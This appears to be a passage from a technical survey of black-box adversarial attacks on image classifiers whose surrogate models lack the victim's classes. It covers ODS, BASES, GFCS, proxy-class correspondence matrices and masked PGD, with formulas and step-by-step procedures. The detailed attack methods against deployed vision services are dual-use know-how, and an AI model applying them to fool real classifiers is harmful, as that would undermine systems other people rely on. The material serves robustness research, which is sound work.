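Those 2,000 images came from CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of photographs with the same ten classes as the victim's CIFAR-10. With dropout, the attack needed 392 queries on average, compared with 111 when the surrogates were trained on the victim's own 50,000 training images. It needed more queries because the surrogates' images were both different and fewer. With 10,000 images, the average was 212. The experiment is good evidence that surrogates can help without the victim's training data, but it does not test missing classes.

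BASES depends most heavily on the lookup. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give each surrogate a weight wᵢ and run a white-box attack on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

Σᵢ wᵢ L(fᵢ(x), y*)

Here fᵢ is the i-th surrogate and y* is the target class. The attacker first queries the victim with the resulting image. If it fails, the attacker raises and lowers one weight at a time, creates a new image for each setting, and keeps the one that brings the victim's output closest to the target class.

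The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the attacker can favour one surrogate over another but cannot reverse a gradient. If all the surrogates are ImageNet networks and the attacker copies a Food101 class number into y*, they all push the image towards the same wrong class, whatever the weights. In the linear example, BASES with this one surrogate would keep moving in the wrong direction along "B minus A".

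Using BASES with 20 surrogates and matching classes, Cai and colleagues reached 93.2% success in targeted attacks on VGG-19, with an average of 2.8 queries. Liu and colleagues later measured an average success rate of 22.5% for BASES across four older ImageNet networks, with three surrogates and a perturbation limit of 12/255 instead of 16/255. With three surrogates, the attacker has only three weights to adjust, so success depends on how well the surrogates' own attack transfers. Cai and colleagues had also found much lower success with four surrogates than with 20.

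Liu and colleagues write that the effectiveness of attacks such as P-RGF and GFCS "declines dramatically" when the victim's training set is unknown, because the victim's output categories may not match the surrogates'. The attacks' formulas support this explanation. However, Liu and colleagues included only methods they considered applicable to this setting in their comparison on Food101 and ObjectNet, so it does not measure whether the omitted attacks fail.

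### When the surrogate has the source class

A surrogate that has only the source class can still guide an untargeted attack. Suppose a Food101 victim gives a photograph logits of 6 for pizza, 4 for garlic bread and 1 for paella. An ImageNet surrogate has an output for pizza but not for the other two. The attacker follows the gradient that lowers the surrogate's pizza score. If the victim's pizza logit falls to 3 and the others stay the same, the victim predicts garlic bread, so the attack succeeds.

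P-RGF and Subspace Attack work this way without any change, provided the attacker supplies the surrogate's own class number for pizza. The loss in GFCS as published would still include a term for garlic bread. The attacker would have to drop that term or replace it with one for the surrogate's own runner-up, a small change that doesn't affect the test on the victim.

This explains how attacks can succeed on commercial services with unfamiliar labels. Cai and colleagues used BASES on Google Cloud Vision, which has labels for objects, places, activities, animals and products. They describe its label set as very different from ImageNet's and largely unknown to them. With 20 ImageNet surrogates, their untargeted attacks changed the top label for 91% of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries. Feng and colleagues could likewise include P-RGF and Subspace Attack in their untargeted test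 on Imagga because the test photographs came from ImageNet.

The Google test provides little evidence about missing source classes. The photographs came from an ImageNet-style collection with known labels, and Cai and colleagues kept only those that the service classified correctly. The surrogates therefore had an output for what each photograph showed, and the service had a suitable label for it. The criterion for success was also generous, since any new top label counted, so a change from "bus" to "vehicle" would have been enough.

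If the target is paella, lowering the pizza score is not enough, because garlic bread then ranks first and paella is still 3 points behind. The attacker can keep searching with the victim's scores, but the surrogate has no output for either class, so the search directions must come from something other than its class scores.

GFCS may have failed in Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks on a tagging service partly because they allowed only 500 queries per image, and not only because target classes were missing. On four ImageNet networks with matching classes, their targeted GFCS attacks averaged 4,780 queries and succeeded on 80.1% of images. Many attacks on the tagging service would therefore probably have failed within 500 queries even if the surrogate had an output for every target.

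## Search directions that need no shared class

An ImageNet surrogate has no class for paella or pho, but it still produces 1,000 scores for a photograph of either dish. A change in texture or colour shifts the scores for "plate", "soup bowl" and hundreds of other classes, and may also affect the victim's output. The attacker can therefore look for changes that shift the surrogate's scores in any way, and use the victim's outputs to choose among them.

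### Random weights on every output

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, turned this idea into a method called output-diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker obtains one search direction as follows:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the surrogate's C classes. Together the weights form a list w.
2. Multiply each class score by its weight, add up the results, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image.
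3. Scale the gradient to length one.

In symbols, with f(x) for the list of the surrogate's logits z₁, …, z_C, the direction is

q = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖ = Σₖ wₖ∇zₖ / ‖Σₖ wₖ∇zₖ‖

None of this requires querying the victim. The formula uses all of the surrogate's outputs but contains no source class, target class or true label, so it works even if the two models have no classes in common or have different numbers of classes. Errors in numbering the surrogate's classes also do no harm, because all the weights come from the same distribution and shuffling the outputs leaves every direction as likely as before.

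Tashiro and colleagues combined ODS with SimBA in an attack called SimBA-ODS, where each step uses a new ODS direction instead of one from a fixed set. The attacker uses the source and target classes only to compute the victim's loss from its scores.

ODS directions are useful because they change a network's scores much more than random noise does. Tashiro and colleagues made ten perturbations of equal size for each of 100 ImageNet images and compared the victim's outputs. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the average distance between outputs was 0.79 for ODS and 0.07 for Gaussian noise. Surrogates with random weights did not produce such varied outputs, so the benefit depends on what the surrogate has learned.

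### The coimage

Every ODS direction is a weighted sum of the surrogate's class-score gradients. At a given image, all such sums form a space called the coimage, which has at most as many dimensions as the surrogate has classes. Lord and colleagues put this limit at 1,000 of 268,203 dimensions for an Inception-v3 surrogate. A small change along any of the remaining dimensions has almost no effect on the surrogate's scores. If the victim responds to similar features, most of a search through the whole image space is wasted.

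The coimage changes with the image, so the attacker has to recompute the gradients as the attack proceeds. Lord and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of directions would work instead. They collected gradients of random class scores from many images, extracted the main directions, and used these as the search directions for SimBA. The fixed directions worked better than single pixels but generally no better than low-frequency wave patterns. GFCS, which computes new gradients at each step, needed far fewer queries than any of these.

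GFCS falls back on ODS directions, which are random combinations of class-score gradients. On images that need the fallback, it typically uses about ten times as many queries on ODS directions as on loss gradients.

An attacker can also use ODS from the start and never look up a class. When the surrogate and victim had the same classes, this took two to three times as many queries as GFCS. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and the same step length for both attacks, SimBA-ODS needed a median of 15 queries on VGG-16, 11 on ResNet-50 and 36 on Inception-v3, while GFCS needed 6, 4 and 18. Their success rates differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. If neither class exists in the surrogate, GFCS has no correct loss gradient to try first, so the attacker may as well begin with ODS.

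### When the coimage beats random search

Whether ODS helps depends on how much of the victim's gradient lies in the surrogate's coimage. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss, scaled to length one, and let r be the length of its projection onto the coimage. The value of r ranges from 0, when every combination of the surrogate's class-score gradients is perpendicular to g, to 1, when some combination points exactly along g.

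Suppose the attacker picks a direction of length one at random from a space of n dimensions, with all directions equally likely. Its squared coordinates add up to one, so by symmetry each averages 1/n. The average squared cosine with g is therefore 1/D for a direction drawn from all D input dimensions. For a direction drawn from a C-dimensional coimage, only the projection of g counts, and the average is r²/C. The coimage is the better place to search if

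r²/C > 1/D, or r > √(C/D)

The threshold is about 0.061 for 1,000 classes and Inception-v3's 268,203 input values, and about 0.026 for 100 classes and 150,528 input values. In the 1,000-class case, r = 0.3 is well above the threshold, and the average squared cosine is 24 times as high as for random directions in the whole image.

Searching a coimage unrelated to the victim would only match random search, because a random C-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction C/D of the gradient's squared length. The threshold is low only because images have far more input values than the surrogate has classes. In the earlier linear example with three inputs and two classes, r is 0.8 but the threshold is 0.82, so searching the coimage is slightly worse than searching at random.

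The calculation assumes that the victim's loss is linear over one step, that the coimage has its full C dimensions, and that the attacker samples it evenly. ODS does not sample evenly, because some class-score gradients are longer than others and many point in similar directions. A better approximation to its average squared cosine is

Σₖ ‖∇zₖ‖²cₖ² / Σₖ ‖∇zₖ‖²

where cₖ is the cosine between the gradient of class k and g. The products of different classes' terms drop out because the weights are independent and average zero. What remains is the average squared cosine over the surrogate's classes, with long gradients counting more. No single class has to correspond to one of the victim's, as long as the gradients are on average slightly better aligned than random directions.

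Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a better attack, because low-frequency patterns already beat random noise and a surrogate is worth using only if it beats them too. The value of r also changes during the attack, and the attacker cannot see it. But because a surrogate's loss gradient lies in its coimage, the absolute value of the cosine that P-RGF estimates is a lower bound on r.

### Surrogates without the test images' classes

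Tashiro and colleagues tested ODS with surrogates that lacked the classes of the test images. They trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the classes in their main experiments. The victim was a standard ResNet-50, and the test set contained 300 images that it classified correctly.

This test combined ODS with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the victim's top label. The attacker starts from an image that already has a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, from an image of the target class. At each step, the attacker moves sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and then slightly towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if its label is still wrong or, in a targeted attack, still the target class. ODS replaces the random noise that normally sets the sideways direction.

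The attack starts from an image that already fools the victim model, so it is judged by how small the perturbation is after a fixed number of queries. The table gives the median l2 norm of that perturbation. HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, estimates the direction of the class boundary from queries alone.

| Attack | Surrogates | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
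|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | None | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | None | 14.86 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 18.25 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | One ResNet-18, 100 other classes | 19.45 | 1.66 | 47.86 | 20.46 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | Five ResNet-18s, 100 other classes | 11.27 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | VGG-19, all classes | 22.68 | 1.52 | 49.18 | 17.75 |
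| Boundary Attack with ODS | Four networks, all classes | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |

After 10,000 queries, the median perturbation with the five mismatched surrogates was less than a quarter of the plain Boundary Attack's in untargeted attacks and less than a third in targeted ones. This is clear evidence that a surrogate's gradients can be useful even when it lacks the source class. Under the common l2 limit of about 12.3 for images of this size, more than half of the targeted attacks would have succeeded with the mismatched surrogates, and fewer than half without surrogates.

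HopSkipJump is a harder baseline to beat than the Boundary Attack, which is inefficient. With five mismatched surrogates, perturbations at 10,000 queries were still about half the size of HopSkipJump's. With a single surrogate, the attack did slightly better than HopSkipJump in the untargeted setting and slightly worse in the targeted one.

It is less clear how much the missing classes weaken the attack. The four full-data networks gave smaller perturbations than the five mismatched ones, but they also had four different architectures and had trained on ten times as many classes, and therefore on many more images. A single mismatched ResNet-18 did nearly as well as a single VGG-19 trained on all 1,000 classes, though the ResNet-18s may have had an advantage because they belong to the same family of architectures as the victim.

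The models' classes also overlapped, unlike those in the split CIFAR-10 test of Feng and colleagues. The victim had all 1,000 ImageNet classes, apparently including the surrogates' 100, so an untargeted attack could succeed by pushing an image into a class the surrogates were trained on. The surrogates had none of the source classes and, if the "classes used" in the main experiments include the targets, none of the target classes. The surrogates' training photographs also came from the same collection as the victim's, so the experiment doesn't show whether ODS would work with a surrogate trained on, say, drawings or medical scans.

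In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), one reviewer valued the experiment because many other attacks use surrogates trained on all of ImageNet. Two reviewers objected to comparing ODS with attacks that have no surrogate, since the attackers then have different knowledge. That objection applies to the first two rows of the table. Those rows help an attacker decide whether a mismatched surrogate is worth training, but they don't show that ODS is the best way to use one.

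### Random weights or the right two classes

Tashiro and colleagues also compared ODS with directions that use class names, running the Boundary Attack with surrogates that had all the victim's classes. These directions gave the image's true class a weight of −1, one other surrogate class a weight of 1, and the rest 0. In untargeted attacks, the median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 7.65 with these directions and 7.57 with ODS. After 10,000 queries, it was 2.01 with these directions and 0.57 with ODS in untargeted attacks, and 16.59 and 3.76 in targeted attacks.

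Knowing the right classes therefore gave no lasting advantage in this label-only attack. Tashiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of directions, all of which lead away from the original class. Lord and colleagues found the opposite ranking in score-based attacks, where GFCS beat SimBA-ODS by trying the loss gradient first. The two results are compatible if the loss gradient works best for quick success and a wider range of directions works best for a long search. A missing class would then do the most harm when the query budget is small.

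### The same surrogates with class scores

The five mismatched surrogates helped less in a score-based attack. Tashiro and colleagues used them in SimBA-ODS and compared it with SimBA using low-frequency wave patterns.

| Directions for SimBA | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave patterns, no surrogate | 100.0% | 909 | 97.0% | 7,114 |
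| ODS, surrogates with 100 other classes | 100.0% | 491 | 94.7% | 6,925 |
| ODS, surrogates with all classes | 100.0% | 242 | 98.3% | 3,503 |

The mismatched surrogates almost halved the number of queries in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks they reduced queries by less than 3%, and the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about seven of the 300 images. The main benefit was a smaller perturbation, with a median l2 norm of 4.92 instead of 7.00.

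Tashiro and colleagues suggest that SimBA-ODS gets stuck because it searches only part of the image space, the coimage. If the victim's gradient is almost perpendicular to the coimage at some point, no choice of weights gives a useful direction, and SimBA stays there because it rejects any step that fails to raise the loss. The Boundary Attack can move on from such a point because it accepts any step that keeps the label wrong. Tashiro and colleagues propose switching temporarily to random directions after many failed steps in a row, but they did not test this.

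### When matching classes are not enough

ODS can also fail when the surrogate has every class it needs. Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNeXt-101 that had been trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool, a method called adversarial training. All the models had ImageNet's classes.

| Surrogate for SimBA | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (wave patterns) | 89.0% | 2,824 |
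| Standard ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 4,337 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 98.0% | 1,066 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 |

The standard ResNet-50 made the attack worse than having no surrogate, even though no class was missing, but the surrogates helped in the untargeted test with 100 other classes. How the two networks were trained can therefore matter more than whether they share the source class. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained can use both kinds of surrogate, which took only slightly more queries than using the better one alone.

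*RobustBlack* (2024) gives a likely reason. It compares the loss gradients of surrogates and victims on 1,000 ImageNet images, and finds that robust victims' gradients are more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the robust surrogate has a very different architecture and size. The similarities are cosines between single gradients, so they give only a lower limit for r, but they suggest that r can vary widely between pairs of models with identical classes.

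### Later attacks that combine surrogate and random directions

Research on attacks that combine queries with surrogates has continued to rely mainly on matching classes. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues place all query attacks that use pretrained surrogates in the category where the surrogate's training data fully overlap with the victim's. The code Tashiro and colleagues released for *Output Diversified Sampling (ODS)* has commands for the main attacks but none for the test with other classes. ODS remained a standard baseline. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, the plain Boundary Attack needed around a million queries per success, while the version with ODS needed around a thousand.

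*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer label-only attack, Prior-OPT, which combines one gradient from each surrogate with a set of random directions. The attacker measures how useful each surrogate's gradient is and weights it accordingly. The random directions can reach parts of the image space that the surrogates' gradients do not cover, which addresses the weakness that Tashiro and colleagues suspected in SimBA-ODS.

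Ma and colleagues derive a condition similar to the break-even rule above. With s surrogate gradients, Prior-OPT estimates the victim's gradient better than the same method without surrogates if the squared cosines of the surrogate gradients add up to more than about 2s/(πD). For one surrogate and D = 150,528 input values, a cosine of about 0.002 is enough. However, the condition compares the two methods at equal numbers of directions, and Prior-OPT needs several queries for each surrogate gradient but only one for each random direction.

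In their experiments, after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the mean l2 perturbation from 4.75 to 2.16. On ViT, which has a very different architecture, the same surrogate increased it from 4.57 to 5.20. Adding ConViT, whose design is closer to ViT's, as a second surrogate reduced it to 3.61. All these networks have the same classes.

As published, Prior-OPT still needs a class lookup in untargeted attacks, because each surrogate gradient comes from a margin loss that includes the source class. The formula for combining directions does not depend on where they come from, so an attacker could replace the loss gradients with ODS directions. If these were evenly distributed in the coimage, their squared cosines would average r²/C, and the condition would become

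r > √(2C/(πD))

For 100 classes and 150,528 input values, the threshold would be about 0.021. This version would need no shared class and would not confine the search to the coimage, but Ma and colleagues did not test it.

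## Related classes as substitutes for missing ones

Random directions need no shared class, but they do not lead towards any particular target. An attacker who wants the victim to label an image "pho" may do better to push the image towards a proxy class, the surrogate class that most resembles pho. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, chose proxies based on how the victim labels photographs of the surrogate's classes.

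### The correspondence matrix

The attacker sends the victim unaltered photographs from every surrogate class and counts how often the victim returns each label for each class. The counts form a correspondence matrix, with one row for each surrogate class and one column for each victim class. The victim only has to return its top label. The attacker needs photographs of the surrogate's classes, which are easy to get if the surrogate was trained on a public dataset.

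In this invented example, the attacker sends 100 photographs from each of four ImageNet classes to a victim that knows only four dishes.

| Photographs sent | Pho | Paella | Macarons | Chocolate cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pot | 72 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| Mashed potato | 8 | 30 | 4 | 58 |
| School bus | 5 | 6 | 2 | 87 |
| Umbrella | 4 | 5 | 3 | 88 |

Hot pot is a good proxy for pho because the victim labels 72 hot pot photographs as pho, and no more than 8 from any other row. Mashed potato is the best proxy for paella, but a weak one, because the victim labels 30 mashed potato photographs as paella and also 20 hot pot photographs. Macarons have no proxy.

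The two highest counts are for chocolate cake, but umbrellas and school buses have little in common with cake. This victim apparently labels most things it was not trained on "chocolate cake". An attacker can allow for this by dividing each count by the average of its column. Hot pot then scores 3.2 for pho, mashed potato scores 2.0 for paella, and umbrella scores only 1.5 for chocolate cake. Mashed potato scores 1.6 for macarons, but four photographs are too few to rely on.

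Researchers who reuse trained networks for new tasks build similar matrices. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) describes a greedy method that pairs the row and column with the largest count, removes both, and repeats. In the example, this would pair umbrella with chocolate cake, hot pot with pho, and mashed potato with paella. The last pair would be school bus with macarons, based on two photographs. An attacker doesn't need one-to-one pairs, because the same proxy can serve several targets and it may be better to abandon some targets.

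The attacker builds the matrix once and can reuse it for every later attack on that victim. In their largest test, Inkawhich and colleagues queried the victim with all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. That is ten queries per image if the attacker alters 5,000 images, but five times a common query budget of 10,000 if the attacker alters only one. The matrices looked much the same for victims of different architectures trained on the same classes, so the attacker would not have to rebuild the matrix if the victim's owner changed only the architecture.

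An attacker could also guess proxies from class names, since most of the strong pairs were intuitive, such as lizard and snake. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) chooses target classes for robustness tests by using language models to measure how similar class names are. These similarity scores could also suggest proxies without any queries, though the paper does not use them for that.

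Another option is to choose a substitute class separately for each image. In targeted attacks with Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues start from a direction that leads to the target class in the victim. The same direction may lead to a different class in the surrogate, so they go slightly past the victim's boundary and use the class the surrogate predicts there as the surrogate's target. This would also provide a substitute when the surrogate lacks the victim's target class, but they tested it only on models with matching classes.

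### Pushing an image towards the proxy

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of using a proxy class in place of a target class that the surrogate lacks. The first is an ordinary targeted transfer attack that raises the surrogate's probability for the proxy.

The second uses the surrogate's intermediate layers, whose outputs are called features. For each chosen layer, the attacker trains a small classifier that estimates from the features whether an image belongs to the proxy class. The attacker then looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

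(1/N) Σ_ℓ [ p(proxy | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖ ]

where f_ℓ(x) is the list of features at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over N layers. The first term rewards features typical of the proxy, and the second rewards any large change from the original features. The second term probably had little effect in these tests, because its weight η was at most 0.00001.

Both attacks took ten steps with an l-infinity limit of 16/255 and used several surrogates at once. The attacker sends no queries while creating the perturbation.

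### Success in three test environments

For the first two tests, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "large vehicle". They trained the surrogates on 15 of these and the victims on the other 15. Test 1 split related classes between the two, so that the surrogates had house cats and small vehicles, for example, while the victims had big cats and large vehicles. Test 2 left fewer obvious pairs, because all four dog classes went to the surrogates and all the cats and road vehicles went to the victims. The attacked images always came from the victim's classes, so the surrogates lacked both the source class and the target class.

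In the third test, the surrogates had ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the victims had the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. About ten classes occur in both. Of the 20 targets tested, eight had a direct counterpart in ImageNet, such as "volcano", and twelve had only a related class, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite".

The table gives targeted success rates averaged over the tested pairs of target and proxy.

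| Test | Pairs tested | Raising the proxy's probability | Matching the proxy's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, related classes on both sides | 11 | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Test 2, fewer related classes | 10 | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| Places365, target also in ImageNet | 8 | 3.1% | 43.7% |
| Places365, target not in ImageNet | 12 | 2.3% | 26.4% |

Targeted attacks can therefore work when the surrogate lacks both classes, but in these tests success depended largely on using features. An image can cross the surrogate's boundary into "lizard" without making the victim any more likely to classify it as a snake, because the victim's boundaries are elsewhere. Matching the features of lizards is more likely to help, provided the victim responds to similar features.

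The averages overstate how well the attack would do on an arbitrary target, because Inkawhich and colleagues selected promising pairs from the matrix. The eleven pairs in Test 1 cover nine of the victim's 15 classes, and the ten in Test 2 cover seven. Success also varied widely within each test, ranging from 2.1% to 69.2% in Test 1. The highest rate was for dogs, where either of two dog classes counted as a success. A shared class did not guarantee a better result than a related one. "Barn" has an exact counterpart in ImageNet, but attacks on it succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for "campsite".

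Success also depended on the original image. With lizard as the proxy for snake, the victim classified 84% of the altered monkey photographs as snakes, compared with 32% of the clothing photographs. No source class was easiest for every target, so an attacker who can choose the starting image would have to test several.

### Shared features or the victim's habits

A proxy class is most useful if the victim gives its photographs the target label because the two classes share features. But a classifier has to give every photograph some label, so a high count of target labels can also reflect how the victim labels unfamiliar images in general.

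Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as images became less like the training data, a network's outputs tended towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the image, which for a classifier is the share of training images in each class. They traced the effect to features that shrink in the later layers, so that the output depends mostly on constants stored in the network. If half of a food classifier's training photographs showed chocolate cake, it would tend to label very unfamiliar images as chocolate cake.

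This habit is unlikely to explain the high counts of Inkawhich and colleagues, because their classes all had roughly the same number of training images. But a network can favour one class even when the numbers are equal. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) trained a network to separate cats from dogs, using equal numbers of each from CIFAR-10. The network labelled most images of other classes as cats, except for horses, 72.5% of which it labelled as dogs. It also labelled all images of random noise as cats. In a correspondence matrix for this network, a high count under "cat" would be little evidence that a class shares features with cats, but the count for horses under "dog" would suggest that horses and dogs share features.

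Larger tests also show that resemblance affects how networks label unfamiliar images, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) left one class out of training and checked how often its images received the label of the most similar training image. When they measured similarity by pixels, this happened for 24% of images on CIFAR-10, 18% on CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses and 4% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With features from a trained network instead, the figures were 82%, 66% and 12%. All were above chance, but the low ImageNet figures suggest that good proxies may be harder to find for a victim with many classes.

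Some concepts seem to have no proxy among the victim's classes. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet networks on microscope images and on photographs of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The predictions for both were spread over many unrelated classes. An attacker with a surrogate trained on microscope images would probably find no class that an ImageNet victim consistently predicts for them.

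The attack provides a more direct test. If a victim used "large vehicle" for anything strange, perturbing an image towards any proxy would produce that label. Inkawhich and colleagues tried two proxies for several targets, and the two gave very different results.

| Target | Proxy | Images misclassified | Images given the target label | Share of errors that hit the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle (Test 1) | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
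| Large vehicle (Test 1) | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Beetle (Test 1) | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| Beetle (Test 1) | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Large vehicle (Test 2) | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% | 74% |
| Large vehicle (Test 2) | Boat | 48.0% | 6.3% | 13% |

If the errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, 7% of them would hit the target. Pushing towards small vehicles gave a much higher rate than this, and pushing towards boats in Test 1 gave a lower one, even though it caused errors on most images. This is good evidence that small and large vehicles share features that the attack can use.

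It also shows that a high count is not enough, because boat was among the strongest rows for large vehicle in both tests. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude the same. They also suggest that a high count is necessary, but they tested only pairs that had one. Pushing images towards proxies with low counts would show whether the matrix separates useful proxies from useless ones.

A high count can also come from objects that often appear together. Musical instruments were one of the strongest rows for clothing in both tests, perhaps because many photographs of guitars and cellos include the player. The attack made images more like instruments but not necessarily more like clothes, and it reached the target on fewer than 9% of images.

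### Starting a query attack from a proxy

An attacker who can query the victim can use the proxy attack as a first step. Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed each image for ten steps using the surrogates alone, then switched to estimating the victim's gradient with random directions, as in P-RGF without a surrogate. The table shows success rates averaged over eight target-proxy pairs from Tests 1 and 2.

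| Start of the attack | No queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| Proxy's probability raised | 8% | 27% | 51% |
| Proxy's features matched | 43% | 68% | 82% |

Raising the proxy's probability achieved little on its own, but it increased success after 1,000 queries from 32% to 51%. The perturbation must often have moved the image closer to the target class without reaching it. The gain was largest when small vehicles were the proxy for large vehicles. In that case, matching features raised success after 1,000 queries from 17% to 88%.

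These counts leave out the queries used to build the matrix. The baseline has no surrogate, so the comparison does not show whether a proxy is more useful than ODS, which needs neither a matrix nor photographs of the surrogate's classes. Inkawhich and colleagues also did not use the proxy after the first ten steps. An attacker could keep using it as the missing target in GFCS or P-RGF, with the victim's scores to correct a poor choice.

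### Varying the number of shared classes

Inkawhich and colleagues judged by eye how closely the classes in each test were related. Richards and colleagues instead varied the overlap between the two models' classes and training images in steps. They tested untargeted attacks by an attacker who could not query the victim. On CIFAR-100, each model learned 50 of the 100 classes. The two models shared some classes and between 0% and 100% of the training images for those classes. For each combination of class and image overlap, they trained five pairs of models from scratch.

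They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the common transfer procedure that takes repeated steps along the gradient's sign. They measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy and calculated how this drop correlated with each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
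|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attack success depended much more on shared images than on shared classes. In a linear fit, the number of shared classes accounts for about 9% of the variation in success on CIFAR-100 and 5% on Mini-ImageNet (the squared correlations), compared with 66% and 68% for shared images. On CIFAR-100, success was slightly lower when more classes were shared, and Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this.

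Results can also be uneven despite a correlation. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack success rate was 35% when the models shared 50% of their classes and 75% of the images in them, higher than for any neighbouring combination. Results also varied more between repeated runs when the models shared fewer classes, so an attacker with little overlap could do well or badly by chance. Part of this variation may come from testing only images from shared classes, since with two classes in common the result depended heavily on which classes Richards and colleagues happened to draw.

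The perturbation limit was 0.3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is almost five times the 16/255 limit used by Inkawhich and colleagues, and large enough for a person to see easily. The two studies' success rates are therefore not comparable.

When Richards and colleagues adversarially trained both models on Mini-ImageNet, the victim's accuracy under attack fell by up to 5.9 percentage points, with the largest losses when the models shared few classes. Because they changed both models together, the cause could be a weaker victim or a surrogate whose attacks transfer better.

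The total number of classes in the surrogate may matter too. Jalwana and colleagues collected photographs from the web, trained small surrogates on them, and attacked standard ImageNet networks. With three surrogates of fixed architectures, the victims' accuracy fell by 33.6 percentage points when each surrogate had two classes, by 40.3 with 14 classes, and by 53.9 with 25 classes, ten of which are not in ImageNet. Extra classes can therefore help even if the victim lacks some of them, perhaps because the surrogate has to learn more features to tell them apart. The pattern did not hold for a group of four surrogates, where the drop was 61.0 points with 14 classes and 58.1 with 25.

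Jalwana and colleagues created and tested their perturbations on six classes that are also in ImageNet, including gorilla and police van. The source class was therefore shared, so they measured the effect of differences in the rest of the class list, as Richards and colleagues did.

Few other studies vary the class list. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found only four for an attacker who cannot query the victim and whose data or labels partly match the victim's. A more recent test of mismatched models, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), varies the image source and the architecture, but attacker and defender use the same two classes, real and fake.

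### Masked projected gradient descent

An untargeted attack on the surrogate often takes the easiest way out, by pushing the image into a very similar class. If the surrogate knows two breeds of dog, it will turn one into the other. A victim that lacks the second breed may still give the right answer. Richards and colleagues therefore developed masked PGD, which prevents the attack from relying on any one class. Each step runs as follows:

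1. Draw a random mask that keeps some of the surrogate's outputs and multiplies the rest by zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss from the masked outputs, take a small step along its sign, and clip the perturbation to the limit.
3. Repeat with new masks, 100 in their experiments, and average the resulting perturbations.

The earlier example with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" shows the effect. An attacker who wants to move the image away from "cat" raises the loss −log p_cat, whose gradient is

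−0.133∇z_cat + 0.117∇z_dog + 0.016∇z_fox

Apart from lowering the cat score, nearly all of the push is towards "dog". If the mask sets the dog score to zero, the gradient becomes

−0.024∇z_cat + 0.018∇z_fox

and the image moves towards "fox" instead. The smaller numbers do not matter because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The average over many masks favours changes that move the image away from "cat" whichever other classes are available, and these are more likely to work on a victim with a different list.

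A masked class has a score of zero, so it still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, but it no longer contributes a direction to the gradient. The published algorithm allows the mask to cover the image's own class. When it does, the gradient only raises the scores of other classes.

The method takes so much computation that Richards and colleagues cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 250 to make it feasible. They give the total as 250,000 gradient computations, but 250 steps with 100 masks each require only 25,000, so their figure is ten times too high unless they used 1,000 masks per step. Even 25,000 is 25 times as many as ordinary PGD needs for 1,000 steps. The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours.

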